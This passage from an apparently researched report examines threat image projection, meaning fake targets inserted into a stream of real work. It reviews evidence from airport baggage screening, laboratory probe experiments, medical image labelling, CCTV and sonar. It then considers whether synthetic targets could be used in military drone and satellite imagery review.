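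Most of the problems were in images of trays holding loose items such as shoes, jackets and wallets. Screeners found a flaw or an implausible scene in 65% of the images where the software had projected a threat onto loose items, but in only 8% of those where it had projected one onto a bag.

The same researchers later measured whether the flaws helped people find the threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). They had 83 other screeners search the 600 images for threats. Each screener saw 150 of them, mixed with 450 images without a threat. The researchers used path analysis, a set of linked regressions in which they specify beforehand which features of an image can affect which others. This let them estimate the effect of a flaw separately from, for example, the effect of objects covering the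 threat.

Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not detectably easier. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that an odd angle draws the eye before the screener has recognised the object. A screener must distinguish a gun from a shoe before noticing that the gun passes through it, and by then has probably found the gun.

An odd angle lowered the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing it everywhere would raise the airport's overall miss rate by only about one point, from 11.7% to 12.8%. The threat's orientation and the objects on top of it had much larger effects.

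This is fairly good evidence that flaws don't inflate the average score much, although it depends on the path model's assumptions. It is weaker evidence that they don't affect comparisons between screeners. If everyone gained one point, the ranking would stay the same, but some people may notice odd angles more readily than others. The analysis used miss rates for images, so it can't show how much screeners differed in this ability. Even a small advantage could affect the ranking at an airport where most true hit rates are within a few points of each other.

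### Why 90% on TIP doesn't mean 90% of real threats

Bags that are unrealistically easy to search distort the score more than flawed images do. Random projection puts some threats in nearly empty bags and trays, but someone smuggling a weapon would probably choose a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images with little clutter, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points.

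Buser and colleagues also found that screeners had a higher hit rate on TIP than in covert tests, and warned that a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of actual threats. The 79% from the covert tests depends on the mix of easy and hard tests the airport chose, just as the TIP score depends on the library, so it isn't a rate for actual threats either. The share of real weapons a screener would find depends on the weapons and how people hid them, so a single percentage can't describe it without those details.

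TIP scores can still show whether one screener does better than another, or whether an airport's screeners are improving, if the difficulty of the images stays about the same.

### Skill, or readiness to press the button?

Screeners can raise their TIP scores by reporting threats more often, and they vary widely in how often they report one. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin baggage study, individual screeners reported a threat in anywhere from 0% to 19% of the bags to which the software had added nothing.

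Two screeners with a d′ of 2.5 are equally good at telling threats from harmless objects, but if one has a false alarm rate of 2% and the other 10%, the first would find 67% of threats and the second 89%. If the evidence from bags with threats varies more than the evidence from harmless bags, as Buser concludes for X-ray screening, the second screener's score would be closer to 82%, which is still much higher than the first's. Retraining the first screener might only teach them to stop more harmless bags.

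Recording false alarms too would help, but cabin systems can't separate them from real finds. Buser and colleagues add that many stops are for a bottle over 100 ml or a laptop left in the bag, so a screener with many alarms may just be strict about liquids. Hofer and Schwaninger proposed recording what the bag search finds, then counting real threats as hits and subtracting them from the alarms. To get an accurate false alarm rate, staff would also have to separate the stops for bottles and laptops.

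Hold-baggage systems avoid this problem. In Hofer and Schwaninger's hold-baggage study, half of the inserted images were bags known to be harmless, and screeners' false alarm rates again varied widely.

Covert tests, like TIP, count only hits, so a screener who readily stops bags will tend to do well on both. The correlation between the two scores is therefore good evidence that screeners with high TIP scores catch more smuggled items, but weaker evidence that they are better at reading X-ray images. TIP scores may be enough for an airport that only wants to know who would stop a weapon. An airport that wants to choose or train skilled screeners also needs to know how many harmless bags they stop.

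### What American covert tests show

The best-known figures on screeners' failures come from covert tests at American airports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001), screeners missed 13% of the FAA's test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. The FAA made the results secret from 1997 but acknowledged that performance in its tests was unsatisfactory.

Those percentages describe the whole checkpoint. FAA agents put some objects in carry-on bags and hid others on their bodies, where X-ray screeners could not see them. A test might fail because of a careless body search, or because a screener noticed something in the image but a colleague then searched the bag badly. *Optimizing Human Performance at U.S. Airports* notes that covert-test reports by several American agencies attribute most failures to human error, but human error can occur in any of these steps.

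The rise from 13% to 20% doesn't clearly show that screeners became worse, either. The FAA used the same type of test in both years, but a change in the objects or hiding places could have produced the difference. At the European airport, an average screener missed an estimated 18% to 65% of guns, depending on the difficulty of the test. The American figures also leave out false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether screeners were poor at spotting weapons or reluctant to stop a bag.

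Covert tests can examine things that TIP can't, such as body searches and what happens after a screener presses the button. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe when they get a message that the software added nothing. That message would also be accurate if the bag held a real gun, and the screener would still have to search the bag.

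## Do inserted targets help people find the real ones?

Airports hope that TIP will both rank screeners correctly and make them better at the job, but a test can do the first without the second. FAA officials expected TIP to make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty, and QinetiQ lists motivation, vigilance and familiarity with threats among TIP's benefits. To test whether TIP improves screening, researchers have to measure how many ordinary targets people find with and without inserted ones.

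### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses in a simulated baggage search, including the speeding tickets and the paired searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets. In that one, volunteers looked for guns and knives, which were rare, without feedback. Partway through, they had a short block in which half of the bags held a weapon. After each answer in this block, the bag stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red, and the volunteer was praised for finding it or told they had missed it.

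When weapons became rare again, the volunteers found more of them than people usually do at that prevalence, but they also raised more false alarms, as happens when people say "yes" more readily. Caruso and colleagues suggest that volunteers judged how common weapons were from the only block with feedback. In that block, they also learned of many misses, whereas feedback during a search for rare targets mostly confirms that "no" was right.

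The extra false alarms could mean many more bag searches at a checkpoint. If a screener with a d′ of 2.5 lowers their criterion, c, from 0.9 to 0.6 after a burst, the miss rate drops from 36% to 26%, but the false alarm rate doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%. If one bag in 314,000 holds a gun, the airport would have to search about 49,000 more bags for each extra gun it finds. The trade-off would look better if the screener also found more of the other threats, but the airport would still have to do the extra searches.

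Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tried the same approach with 125 new American screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The screeners searched five blocks of simulated bags for guns, knives and bombs (Scientific American, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*). In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags held a threat and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags held a threat and the screeners received feedback after every answer. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

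The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than in the first three, so their training had not made them immune to the low-prevalence effect. In the fifth block, they still found a larger share than at the start and were more willing to report a threat.

Every screener went through the burst, so the experiment can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone. But practice doesn't obviously explain why they became more willing to report threats. It is harder to tell how long the benefit lasts, because the fifth block came straight after the burst. Wolfe's skin-lesion study also found a carry-over, but few of its blocks were a day or more apart.

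### Probes scattered through a search

A burst takes people away from real work, which is awkward at a busy checkpoint. TIP instead spreads its fake threats across the shift. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* and then examined what makes probes work.

In their first experiment, 102 students searched sets of 12 items for a letter T. The other items were misshapen Ls. Each student did one set of 250 ordinary trials without an intervention and another with one, in random order. A T appeared on 10% of the ordinary trials, and students got no feedback on them. For 52 students, the intervention was a burst of 50 extra trials halfway through, half of which contained a T. The other 50 students got 50 probes placed randomly among the ordinary trials. Every probe contained a T, and nothing identified it as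 a probe until the student had answered. A red circle then marked the T for three seconds, whether or not the student had found it.

Both interventions helped students find more of the Ts on ordinary trials. The average gain was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the change across students, calculated from the published statistical test. The researchers detected no difference between the burst and the scattered probes. Students also took longer to answer "no" with an intervention (2.99 seconds against 2.76), possibly because they were searching more thoroughly.

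Unlike in 2007, false alarms did not detectably rise. Becker and colleagues infer that the students became better at detecting targets, not just readier to report them. But empty displays were so easy to judge correctly that the false alarm rate was only about 1%, which makes a change in criterion hard to detect. In the fourth experiment, probes raised the overall hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. If a lower criterion alone had caused this, a false alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.5%, which is less than one extra false alarm per person over the 120 target-absent trials in a block. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't calculate d′ or c, and that harder searches could give a different answer.

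### Only the probed letter benefited

An airport can't put every possible weapon in its image library, so it matters whether a probe for one kind of threat helps with others. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Each display had 12 items, six resembling a T and six resembling an O. Each target appeared on 10% of the 150 ordinary trials, and in one block the researchers added 50 probes. Some students saw only one of the letters in their probes, others saw an 80/20 split, and others saw both equally often.

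The table shows the change in a letter's hit rate on ordinary trials, again in standard deviations of that change across students. The middle column, calculated from the design, includes the letter's appearances on both ordinary trials and probes. Without probes, this figure was 10% for both letters.

| Share of probes showing the letter | Trials showing the letter, probes included | Change in hit rate |
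|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students found many more of the letters that were in every probe, but no more of the letters that were in none. The small drop for the letters that were never probed could be due to chance. The gains broadly follow how often each letter appeared overall. (The figure for an even split is probably a little high for its place in the table, because it averages results for both letters, which makes each student's score less noisy.)

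The fourth experiment tested whether people need feedback on the probes. Eighty-one students searched for a T or an O. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. For 38 of the students, a probe looked like an ordinary trial from start to finish.

Probes helped with or without feedback, and Becker and colleagues detected no difference in the size of the gain. For both groups together, the hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently probed letter. It went from 66.9% to 69.9% for the rarely probed letter, which could be chance. Students in the feedback group did better overall, but that comparison includes the block without probes, where nobody received feedback, so it is weak evidence that feedback made the probes more effective. Becker and colleagues also report that the rarely probed letter benefited only with feedback. However, they tested for a change in one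 direction only, and a conventional two-sided test would not have been significant (p = 0.08).

Without feedback, these probes are just extra targets, so this result shows again that people find a larger share of targets when there are more of them. The version with feedback is more informative about TIP. Only the probes led to feedback, so students could tell afterwards which targets the researchers had added, and the probes still helped them find the others.

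### Looking in the right places

The students might have found more targets because they searched longer, accepted weaker evidence, or looked at the more promising items first. Becker and colleagues used an eye tracker in their third experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 items, and again 80% of the probes showed one letter and 20% showed the other.

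The probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of trials containing a target in which students never looked at it fell from 17.8% without probes to 12.5% with them. That drop accounts for about 70% of the improvement. There was no detectable change in how often students looked at a target and rejected it, although 32 people are too few to rule out a small one.

Students also did not search for longer. On displays without a target, they looked at an average of 16.5 of the 24 items when the task had no probes and 16.8 when it did. With probes, though, they favoured items that resembled the frequently probed letter for roughly the first 12 looks. If Ts were common among the probes, students checked the Ls before the Qs.

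This fits the theory that rare targets guide attention less strongly. But it's unclear how much guidance explains the results of the other three experiments, in which students with probes took longer to answer "no". The displays in the eye-tracking experiment held twice as many items, and people may search more carefully when they know a machine is tracking their eyes. So Becker and colleagues don't rule out that part of the benefit comes from a higher quitting threshold.

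This kind of guidance may be weaker when screeners search luggage. Ts and Os share no features, and each has its own set of lookalikes, so a student can easily favour one set over the other. But a bomb may have few features that set it apart from a radio or a laptop.

### Fifty probes in 200 trials

The experiments inserted probes far more often than airports do. Probes made up one in six trials in the first experiment and raised overall prevalence from 10% to 25%. In the second and fourth experiments, they made up one in four trials and raised prevalence from 20% (10% for each letter) to 40%. Airports insert probes into 1% to 4% of bags.

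That may be too few to help, depending on how prevalence affects people at very low rates. If the roughly linear relation that Caruso and colleagues found also holds at those rates, the shift in criterion is proportional to the change in percentage points. Raising prevalence from 10% to 25% would then shift the criterion by about 0.8 standard deviations, while raising it from almost nothing to 2.9% would shift it by only about 0.15.

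The logarithmic curve from the phone game leads to the opposite conclusion, because the effect it predicts depends on how many times more common targets become. The probes in the first experiment made targets 2.5 times as common. TIP at 2.9% makes threats roughly 9,100 times as common as guns alone are at American checkpoints, an increase about ten times as large on a logarithmic scale. The curve must flatten at some point, so TIP's real effect would be smaller than this suggests. Still, we can't conclude from the rate of probes used in the laboratory that 3% is too little.

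Real threats are also much rarer than the students' ordinary targets, and screeners learn this from their messages. A student who sees 50 circled Ts and finds another 20 without a circle knows that both kinds appear, while a screener may learn over years that a threat on the screen is always fictitious. Screeners can't tell real threats from fictitious ones at first sight, so any extra care in the first inspection should help with both. But a screener who comes to regard every threat as a test may search the bag less seriously afterwards.

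### A field experiment with image labellers

Companies that build AI systems often pay people to label the images the systems learn from. Many mix in images with known answers to check the work, so labelling is a convenient setting for studying probes. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by judging medical images. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blast cells.

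A third of the pictures had known answers. Participants received feedback only on these, and their performance on them decided who won prizes of $1 to $30. The other two-thirds represented the real work, and 20% of them showed a blast. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into groups and changed only the known pictures, so that either 20% or 50% of them showed blasts. Participants couldn't tell which pictures were known before they answered.

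When 20% of the known pictures showed blasts, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and had a false alarm rate of about 10% to 15%. When half of the known pictures showed blasts, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The real work was the same in both cases, so the mix of known pictures affected how people judged it.

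The rise in false alarms suggests that participants lowered their criterion, becoming more willing to report a blast, as in the 2007 baggage experiment. The prizes may have encouraged this. To score highest on the known pictures, a participant should require stronger evidence before reporting a blast when 20% of them show blasts, and favour neither answer when half do. Participants couldn't tell which pictures counted towards their score, so the best way to win was to apply the same standard to all of them. Airports that reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores give them a similar incentive.

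All of the groups had known pictures mixed in, so the experiment can't show that inserting some is better than inserting none. Participants also judged a single cell in each picture and didn't have to search for it. (Two of the authors, Epping and Duhaime, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.)

### Correcting the answers instead of the people

Known images can also be useful after the work is done. In half of the groups, participants didn't answer yes or no but used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast. Epping and colleagues then used the known pictures to work out how to correct these estimates. If p is the estimate, the corrected value f satisfies

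ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

β moves all the estimates up or down, and α spreads them out or draws them together. A computer finds the values of α and β that best fit the pictures with known answers, then applies them to the rest.

Correcting each person's estimates separately increased misses when 20% of the known pictures showed blasts. If a corrected estimate above 50% counted as "yes", people missed about 60% of blasts, although the false alarm rate fell to about 3%. Some of this is expected, because a 50% cutoff treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which favours a strict criterion when targets are uncommon.

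The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected estimates for each picture and corrected the average as well. This reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms still at about 3%. A majority vote among nine people who had answered yes or no missed 28%. The averages for blasts had been consistently too low, and the second correction moved many of them above 50%.

Collecting more votes may not be enough to prevent misses. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 10% of the cells were blasts. Individuals missed 51% of the blasts, and a majority vote among seven people missed even more, because a majority is likely to be wrong when most individuals are.

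The correction doesn't require people to change how they judge images, so they don't have to be persuaded that targets are more common than they are. But it needs several judgements of each image, preferably as probabilities, and an airport can't have nine people judge every bag.

### Evidence from airports and other workplaces

The most direct evidence from working screeners is a comparison by Catchpole and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues describe briefly. Threat detection increased at airports that had adopted TIP compared with airports that had not, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging.

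This is encouraging, but the summary leaves out the size of the increase and how Catchpole and colleagues measured detection. If they used the same kind of fictitious images that TIP inserts, screeners who worked with TIP would have had practice for the test that might not help them find real weapons. The airports that adopted TIP may also have had better training or newer machines. A comparison of airports is much stronger if the ones that get the system are chosen at random.

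Cutler and Paddock's 2009 analysis of TIP is mainly useful for its practical advice. They, Catchpole's team and other researchers argue that TIP's benefits may depend on its settings, such as which threats are in the library, how often they appear and what screeners learn about the kinds they miss. The probe experiments support the point about the library. But TIP results are secret in the United States, so outsiders can't compare American airports that use different settings.

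The covert tests at the European airport show that TIP scores measure something useful, but not that TIP produced the skill.

Military sonar operators face a similar problem. They wait for weak or brief signals that seldom come, and usually nobody tells them what they missed. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) describes four experiments on a remedy that combined artificial signals with feedback on performance. A second-hand summary in a mailing-list post, *Using sound to modulate attention*, says that the remedy appears to have improved detection. But an improvement from the combination wouldn't show whether the signals or the feedback caused it.

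A test with a breast-screening task was less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials, another name for probes, did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case. The catch trials may still have had an effect. Double screening is a demanding standard, because a second reader can find what the first one missed. And if catch trials mainly make people readier to say "yes", they could reduce misses without improving sensitivity. But on this evidence, an organisation that can afford two readers has little reason to replace one of them with probes.

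These studies make it likely that inserted targets help people find similar real ones, at least for a while and at the high rates used in the laboratory. None of them compares how many real or smuggled weapons similar screeners find with TIP on and with it off. TIP may well help screeners find real threats, but nobody has publicly shown by how much.

### Could probes make other targets easier to miss?

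If probes help by directing attention to certain features, they may direct it away from others. In an invented example, a display has 12 items that resemble a T and 12 that resemble an O, and people stop after inspecting 16. With no preference, they inspect eight of each, so they look at two-thirds of the Ts and Os present. If probes lead them to inspect ten T-like items and six O-like ones, they look at 83% of the Ts but only half of the Os.

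The experiments don't settle whether probes make people worse at finding a kind of target that never appears in them. For the letter that never appeared in a probe, the average change was −0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.40 to 0.08, which is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a very small gain. None of the experiments showed any sign of a loss for letters that appeared in 20% of the probes, so a few probes for each kind of target may be enough to prevent a loss.

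Dilution could also explain part of any loss in the laboratory. The researchers added probes as extra trials, which reduced the share of trials with the unprobed letter from 10% to 7.5%. TIP usually projects its threats into bags already on the belt, so real threats of other kinds stay as common as before. They become rarer only as a share of all the threats a screener sees.

The mix of inserted targets may matter too. Medical Xpress reports a suggestion, based on the phone game, that common items may make people more likely to miss unusual ones. Bombs made up about two-thirds of the European airport's library, so screeners there might become better at finding bombs than at finding a weapon that doesn't resemble anything in the library.

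How similar a probe must be to the real targets is still unclear. In the 2007 study, the burst helped even though its guns and knives differed from those volunteers had to find in the rest of the task. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied probes might lead people to look for weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. However, in a training experiment reported in Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, sixteen volunteers learned to spot knives in X-ray images more efficiently, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes.

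One way around the problem is to teach people what harmless things look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item before searching simulated bags for threats. Across four experiments, they searched effectively by ruling out what they recognised. This training doesn't require anyone to predict which weapons people will try to bring through. However, the experiments tested novices in a laboratory, and a smuggler could still hide a weapon inside one of the 14 familiar items.

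## Could synthetic targets be inserted into ISR review?

No published trial seems to have tested inserted targets in the review of drone or satellite imagery, though armed forces may use them without saying so. The nearest public evidence comes from closed-circuit television (CCTV) and sonar.

### Inserted targets in CCTV

The British Home Office wanted to know how well CCTV operators perform in ordinary work. Its scientists had tested operators with filmed scenes, but the operators knew they were being tested and probably concentrated harder than usual. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007), in *Threat image projection in CCTV*, proposed testing them during normal shifts instead. Software would add a threat to the live feed at a random moment, and the operator would have to respond.

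The Home Office team inserted images that had little to do with crime, including dogs and numbers, and compared how well people noticed them on different arrangements of monitors, according to Donald's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* (2011). The team did not measure whether people noticed real incidents, so a high score would have shown that an operator was looking at the screen, but not that they would spot a theft.

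In 2003, Andrew, Landgrebe and Donald tested inserted images in footage from diamond processing plants. One group watched footage with inserts, which ranged from simple shapes to still figures in the posture of a thief, and the other watched footage without them. The session lasted almost four hours, with three short breaks. Both groups did about equally well in the first 70 minutes. The group with inserts did slightly better for the next 70 minutes and slightly worse for the last 70, but chance could explain these differences.

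For her thesis, Donald showed a 90-minute video of people at work to 29 specialist surveillance operators, 13 general control-room operators and 31 novices. Some participants saw no inserts, some saw images unrelated to the task, and some saw images of the behaviour they were looking for. Each instance of that behaviour in the video lasted at most two seconds. Participants found only half of the instances, although all were visible, and neither kind of insert detectably changed hits or false alarms.

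People noticed most of the inserts, but those who noticed more of them did not find more of the real behaviour. Some reported many inserts and hardly any real behaviour, perhaps because they were waiting for something to pop up on the screen. Donald concludes that organisations should not use insert-detection scores to judge CCTV operators.

These results are discouraging, but they don't rule out a benefit. With about 24 people in each group, the thesis experiment had a less than even chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. The inserts also differed from those at airports. They appeared abruptly and stood out from the scene, so people could find them without searching, and nobody received feedback. Donald made them conspicuous to keep people alert, and participants said the inserts woke them up, but only briefly.

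### Injected signals in sonar

Mackie and colleagues had more success giving sonar operators both artificial signals and feedback. Operators detected targets much sooner, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on. They also spent more time looking at the display. They became more willing to report a target and more efficient at detecting one, while false alarms rose modestly. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators on prototype displays, confirmed the benefits.

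The researchers found that the higher rate of signals did not fully explain the improvement, which suggests that feedback mattered. Differences in feedback could be one reason the CCTV inserts failed. But sonar operators look for a faint signal, whereas CCTV operators interpret what people are doing. The sonar result is therefore more encouraging for analysts who look for particular objects than for those who watch for unusual behaviour.

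### Bags and surveillance scenes

The two kinds of work differ in several ways that affect how an inserted target would work.

| | Baggage X-ray | ISR imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Still, and available until the screener decides | Still, or video that moves on |
| Targets | Mostly items on a known list | Open-ended, including unusual behaviour |
| Checking a suspicion | Staff search the bag by hand | The scene may have passed, and a second look may need another flight |
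| Learning the answer | Within minutes if the screener stops the bag, seldom otherwise | Often late or never |
| Harm from a false report | A delay and an unnecessary search | Wasted flights, a false record, or at worst a strike on the wrong people |

Manual bag searches make TIP fairly safe in airports. If the software fails to tell the screener that a gun was fictional, staff open the bag and find nothing. An analyst who reports a fictional missile launcher can't check it with a similar search, and people who never saw the image may act on the report.

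Synthetic targets would be easier to use with still images than with near-live video. With a still image, the analyst has time to look again, and software can show the original image after a test. With near-live video, an analyst who stops to deal with a test may miss something real.

### Making a target look real

A gun in an X-ray image is partly transparent, but a truck in a photograph hides whatever is behind it and casts a shadow. In video, an inserted truck must also stay correctly positioned on the road as the aircraft circles, pass behind trees, and match the blur and colour of each frame.

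Work on three-dimensional baggage scans gives some idea of the effort needed to insert even one motionless object into the image of a closed bag. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, 2020) reports that early attempts left obvious artefacts that let screeners recognise the insert. Its method looks for empty space in the bag, or failing that for soft contents such as clothes. It turns the threat to fit, avoids leaving it floating in mid-air, and adds the distortions that metal causes in such scans.

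Different sensors add further problems. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Adding Context to Full-Motion Video for Improved Surveillance and Situational Awareness* contrasts the detailed "soda straw" view of a drone camera zoomed in on a street with that of a wide-area sensor, which covers far more ground at only two or three frames a second. If both watch the same street, a synthetic truck has to appear in both feeds, or the analyst may notice the discrepancy. In an infrared image, the truck needs a plausible heat pattern. In a radar image, the same truck can look very different from another angle.

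Several organisations already make synthetic imagery, but mainly to train software. In 2022, SpaceNews reported that the NGA expected synthetic images to help with objects that satellites seldom photograph, such as particular submarines. The defence company L3Harris was producing optical and radar images and could vary the background, weather and sun angle. US Special Operations Command has sought tools for synthetic optical and infrared data, according to IMV Europe's *US seeks synthetic data platform to train drone computer vision*.

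Synthetic images that are good enough to train software may not fool an analyst. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) describes drone-style pictures of tanks, some from a game engine and some from an AI image generator. The researchers found it hard to reproduce smoke that partly hides a tank. They removed the generator's worst mistakes but kept some tanks without a main gun, an error an analyst would probably notice. Adding either kind of picture to real ones still improved the software's detection of real vehicles by roughly 10%.

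A simpler option is to reuse old recordings that contain real targets, much as Evans and colleagues added old mammograms to a clinic's work. This avoids artefacts and suits an analyst who receives separate images or clips from many places, but not one who has watched the same village all day. Even with separate images, analysts often look up a site's history, and they would recognise a fictional launcher as fake because no other image of the site shows it. Probes therefore fit the first quick look at an image better than the longer analysis that follows.

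### Analysts who look for fakes

Analysts have good reason to watch for fabricated images, because an enemy could plant them. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) recommends continuously training intelligence analysts in forensic checks, including searching for visual artefacts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports a benefit from such training among US government analysts.

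This training conflicts with synthetic probes. As analysts get better at spotting fabricated images, probes become a worse measure of how well they search. Probes could also undermine the training, because an analyst who has seen hundreds of slightly artificial trucks, all of them tests, may assume that an enemy's forgery is another test and ignore it.

Giving analysts a separate answer for "this looks fabricated" might reduce both problems. The organisation could discard any probe that many people recognise as artificial, and analysts would have a reason to report a real forgery. Someone would still have to investigate each report that wasn't about a probe. Software would help only partly, at least with satellite imagery. Researchers had seldom studied how to detect and locate forgeries in it, according to *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite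 Images* (2022).

### Choosing what to insert

Laboratory probes mainly helped people find targets similar to the probes, so a library of synthetic tanks may do little to help someone find a missile launcher under a tarpaulin. The list of possible targets is also longer than at an airport, and it changes as adversaries adapt. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* points out that hostile forces try to camouflage their movements and blend into the civilian population.

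Unusual behaviour is even harder to insert, because experts may disagree about what counts as unusual. If the library contains only cases on which experts agree, the score will measure only the clearer part of the job. A high score for finding vehicles, for example, would be weak evidence that an analyst understands the routine of a village.

Software could choose probes to suit each analyst. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes this idea for cargo screeners, where an operator who struggles with cluttered images would see more of them. This could make practice more useful, but it would distort the score, because an analyst who gets harder probes will find fewer of them. One solution is to choose some probes at random, score only those, and use the rest for practice.

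The library should also include clips known to contain nothing of interest, so the organisation can measure each analyst's false alarm rate. Old clips would be suitable if several experts have already checked them, and so would clips of harmless objects that resemble a target.

### How many shifts a score would take

Suppose an analyst reviews 400 clips in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. If 2.9% of the clips contain a probe, as at the European airport, the analyst sees an average of 11.6 probes a shift. The table shows how long it would take to collect the numbers of responses that Buser and colleagues found necessary at that airport. It first gives the times for one overall score, then for separate scores on four equally common types of target.

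| Reliability at the airport | Probes needed | Shifts for one overall score | Shifts for four separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | about 11 | about 43 |
| 0.8 | 214 | about 18 | about 74 |
| 0.9 | 481 | about 41 | about 166 |

An overall score could be ready within a month, but separate scores for each type of target would take most of a year at the highest standard. By then, the analyst may have improved or changed jobs.

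The airport figures may not apply to analysts, because the number of probes depends on how much people differ. If h is the average hit rate, V is the variance of people's true hit rates and r is the required reliability, the number of probes is approximately

k = r/(1 − r) × [h(1 − h) − V]/V

Suppose analysts find 60% of probes on average. If their true hit rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, each analyst must see 54 probes, or about five shifts' worth, for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7. If the standard deviation is only three points, each analyst must see about 620 probes, which would take 53 shifts. An organisation would have to estimate the average and standard deviation from a trial before using the scores. It would also need evidence that people who find more probes find more real targets, since the CCTV scores failed that test.

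A faster insertion rate would shorten the wait but use up the library sooner. Even at 2.9%, an analyst who works 200 shifts a year would see about 2,300 probes. The aviation rules that Wang and colleagues cite require a library of at least 1,000 images. With a library of 1,000, each image would come up more than twice a year, and analysts may well remember a distinctive clip.

### Before or after the pre-filter

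A probe inserted after the pre-filtering software tests only the analyst, while one inserted earlier tests the software and the analyst together, because the software may discard the probe before anyone sees it.

The strict filter in the earlier example passes 70% of targets to reviewers, who find 93% of those. Probes inserted before the filter would give a hit rate of 65% for the filter and reviewers combined, while probes inserted after it would give 93% for the reviewers alone. Both figures are correct, but a commander who wants to know how many targets the organisation misses needs the combined one.

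The lower figure is accurate only if the filter passes synthetic targets at the same rate as real ones. If it passes 90% of the synthetic targets but still only 70% of the real ones, the combined hit rate for synthetic targets would be 84%. The organisation would then think it misses about one target in six when it actually misses about one in three.

There is good reason to expect the filter to treat synthetic targets differently from real ones. In the tank study, software trained only on synthetic pictures did worse on real ones than software also trained on real pictures. UAV Austin, a drone project that pastes artificial targets into aerial photographs, notes that its models quickly learn to identify the fakes by their edge artefacts and predictable colours. The problem would be worse if a company trained the filter on images from the same source as the probes, because the filter might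 then recognise the probes more easily than real targets.

An organisation can check this by running recorded real targets and synthetic ones through the filter and comparing how many of each it passes. With 200 of each and a pass rate of about 70%, chance could produce a difference of up to nine percentage points, so a smaller bias could go unnoticed. There may not be 200 real recordings of the rarest targets.

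A probe inserted after the filter may look out of place if it is set in a randomly chosen field, because the clips that pass the filter are not typical of the raw imagery. If the software also draws boxes around suspected targets, a probe without a box tests something different from a probe with one, as with explosive alarms at airports.

### When to reveal the fiction

Airport screeners are told at once that a threat was fictional. The best time to tell an analyst is probably when they mark a target, before they write a report about it. Otherwise, an analyst who finds 80% of the 11.6 probes and spends ten minutes writing up each one would spend about 93 minutes of an eight-hour shift on those reports.

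Giving feedback on misses is more difficult. If an analyst misses a synthetic target in a still image, the software can point it out and then show the original image without it. With live video, an immediate message would draw the analyst's eyes away from the feed. A replay at the next break would be safer, although we don't know whether delayed feedback works as well. Leaving out the feedback would save time, but analysts would lose one of their few ways to learn what they miss.

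Once the software reveals a probe, the analyst may assume the rest of the scene is clear, but a real vehicle could be elsewhere in the picture or underneath the inserted one. The analyst therefore has to review the original clip without the insert, which takes another 72 seconds in this example, or about 14 minutes a shift for all the probes. The software also has to keep the original clip, because the real scene will have changed by then.

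### Keeping fictional targets out of real decisions

A synthetic target could be passed on to people who plan strikes. Knogin, a video-analysis software company, advertises a system that locates targets in drone video and feeds their positions directly into options for attacking them. If a synthetic target were inserted before such software processed the video, it could reach those planners without any analyst making a mistake.

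The safest arrangement is to add the probe only to the picture on one analyst's screen and leave the stored imagery unchanged, so that databases, other analysts and automatic systems never receive it. The workstation should also block any report about the probe, and stop inserting probes if the block fails. But analysts also talk to colleagues and send messages outside the reporting system, which is another reason to tell them a target is synthetic as soon as they mark it.

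Live probes cannot test the filter under this arrangement, because they would have to enter the stream before the software processes it. An organisation could instead test the filter on a copy of the system with no connection to real users. It could then combine the result with the analysts' scores, but this would miss any tendency of people and software to overlook the same targets.

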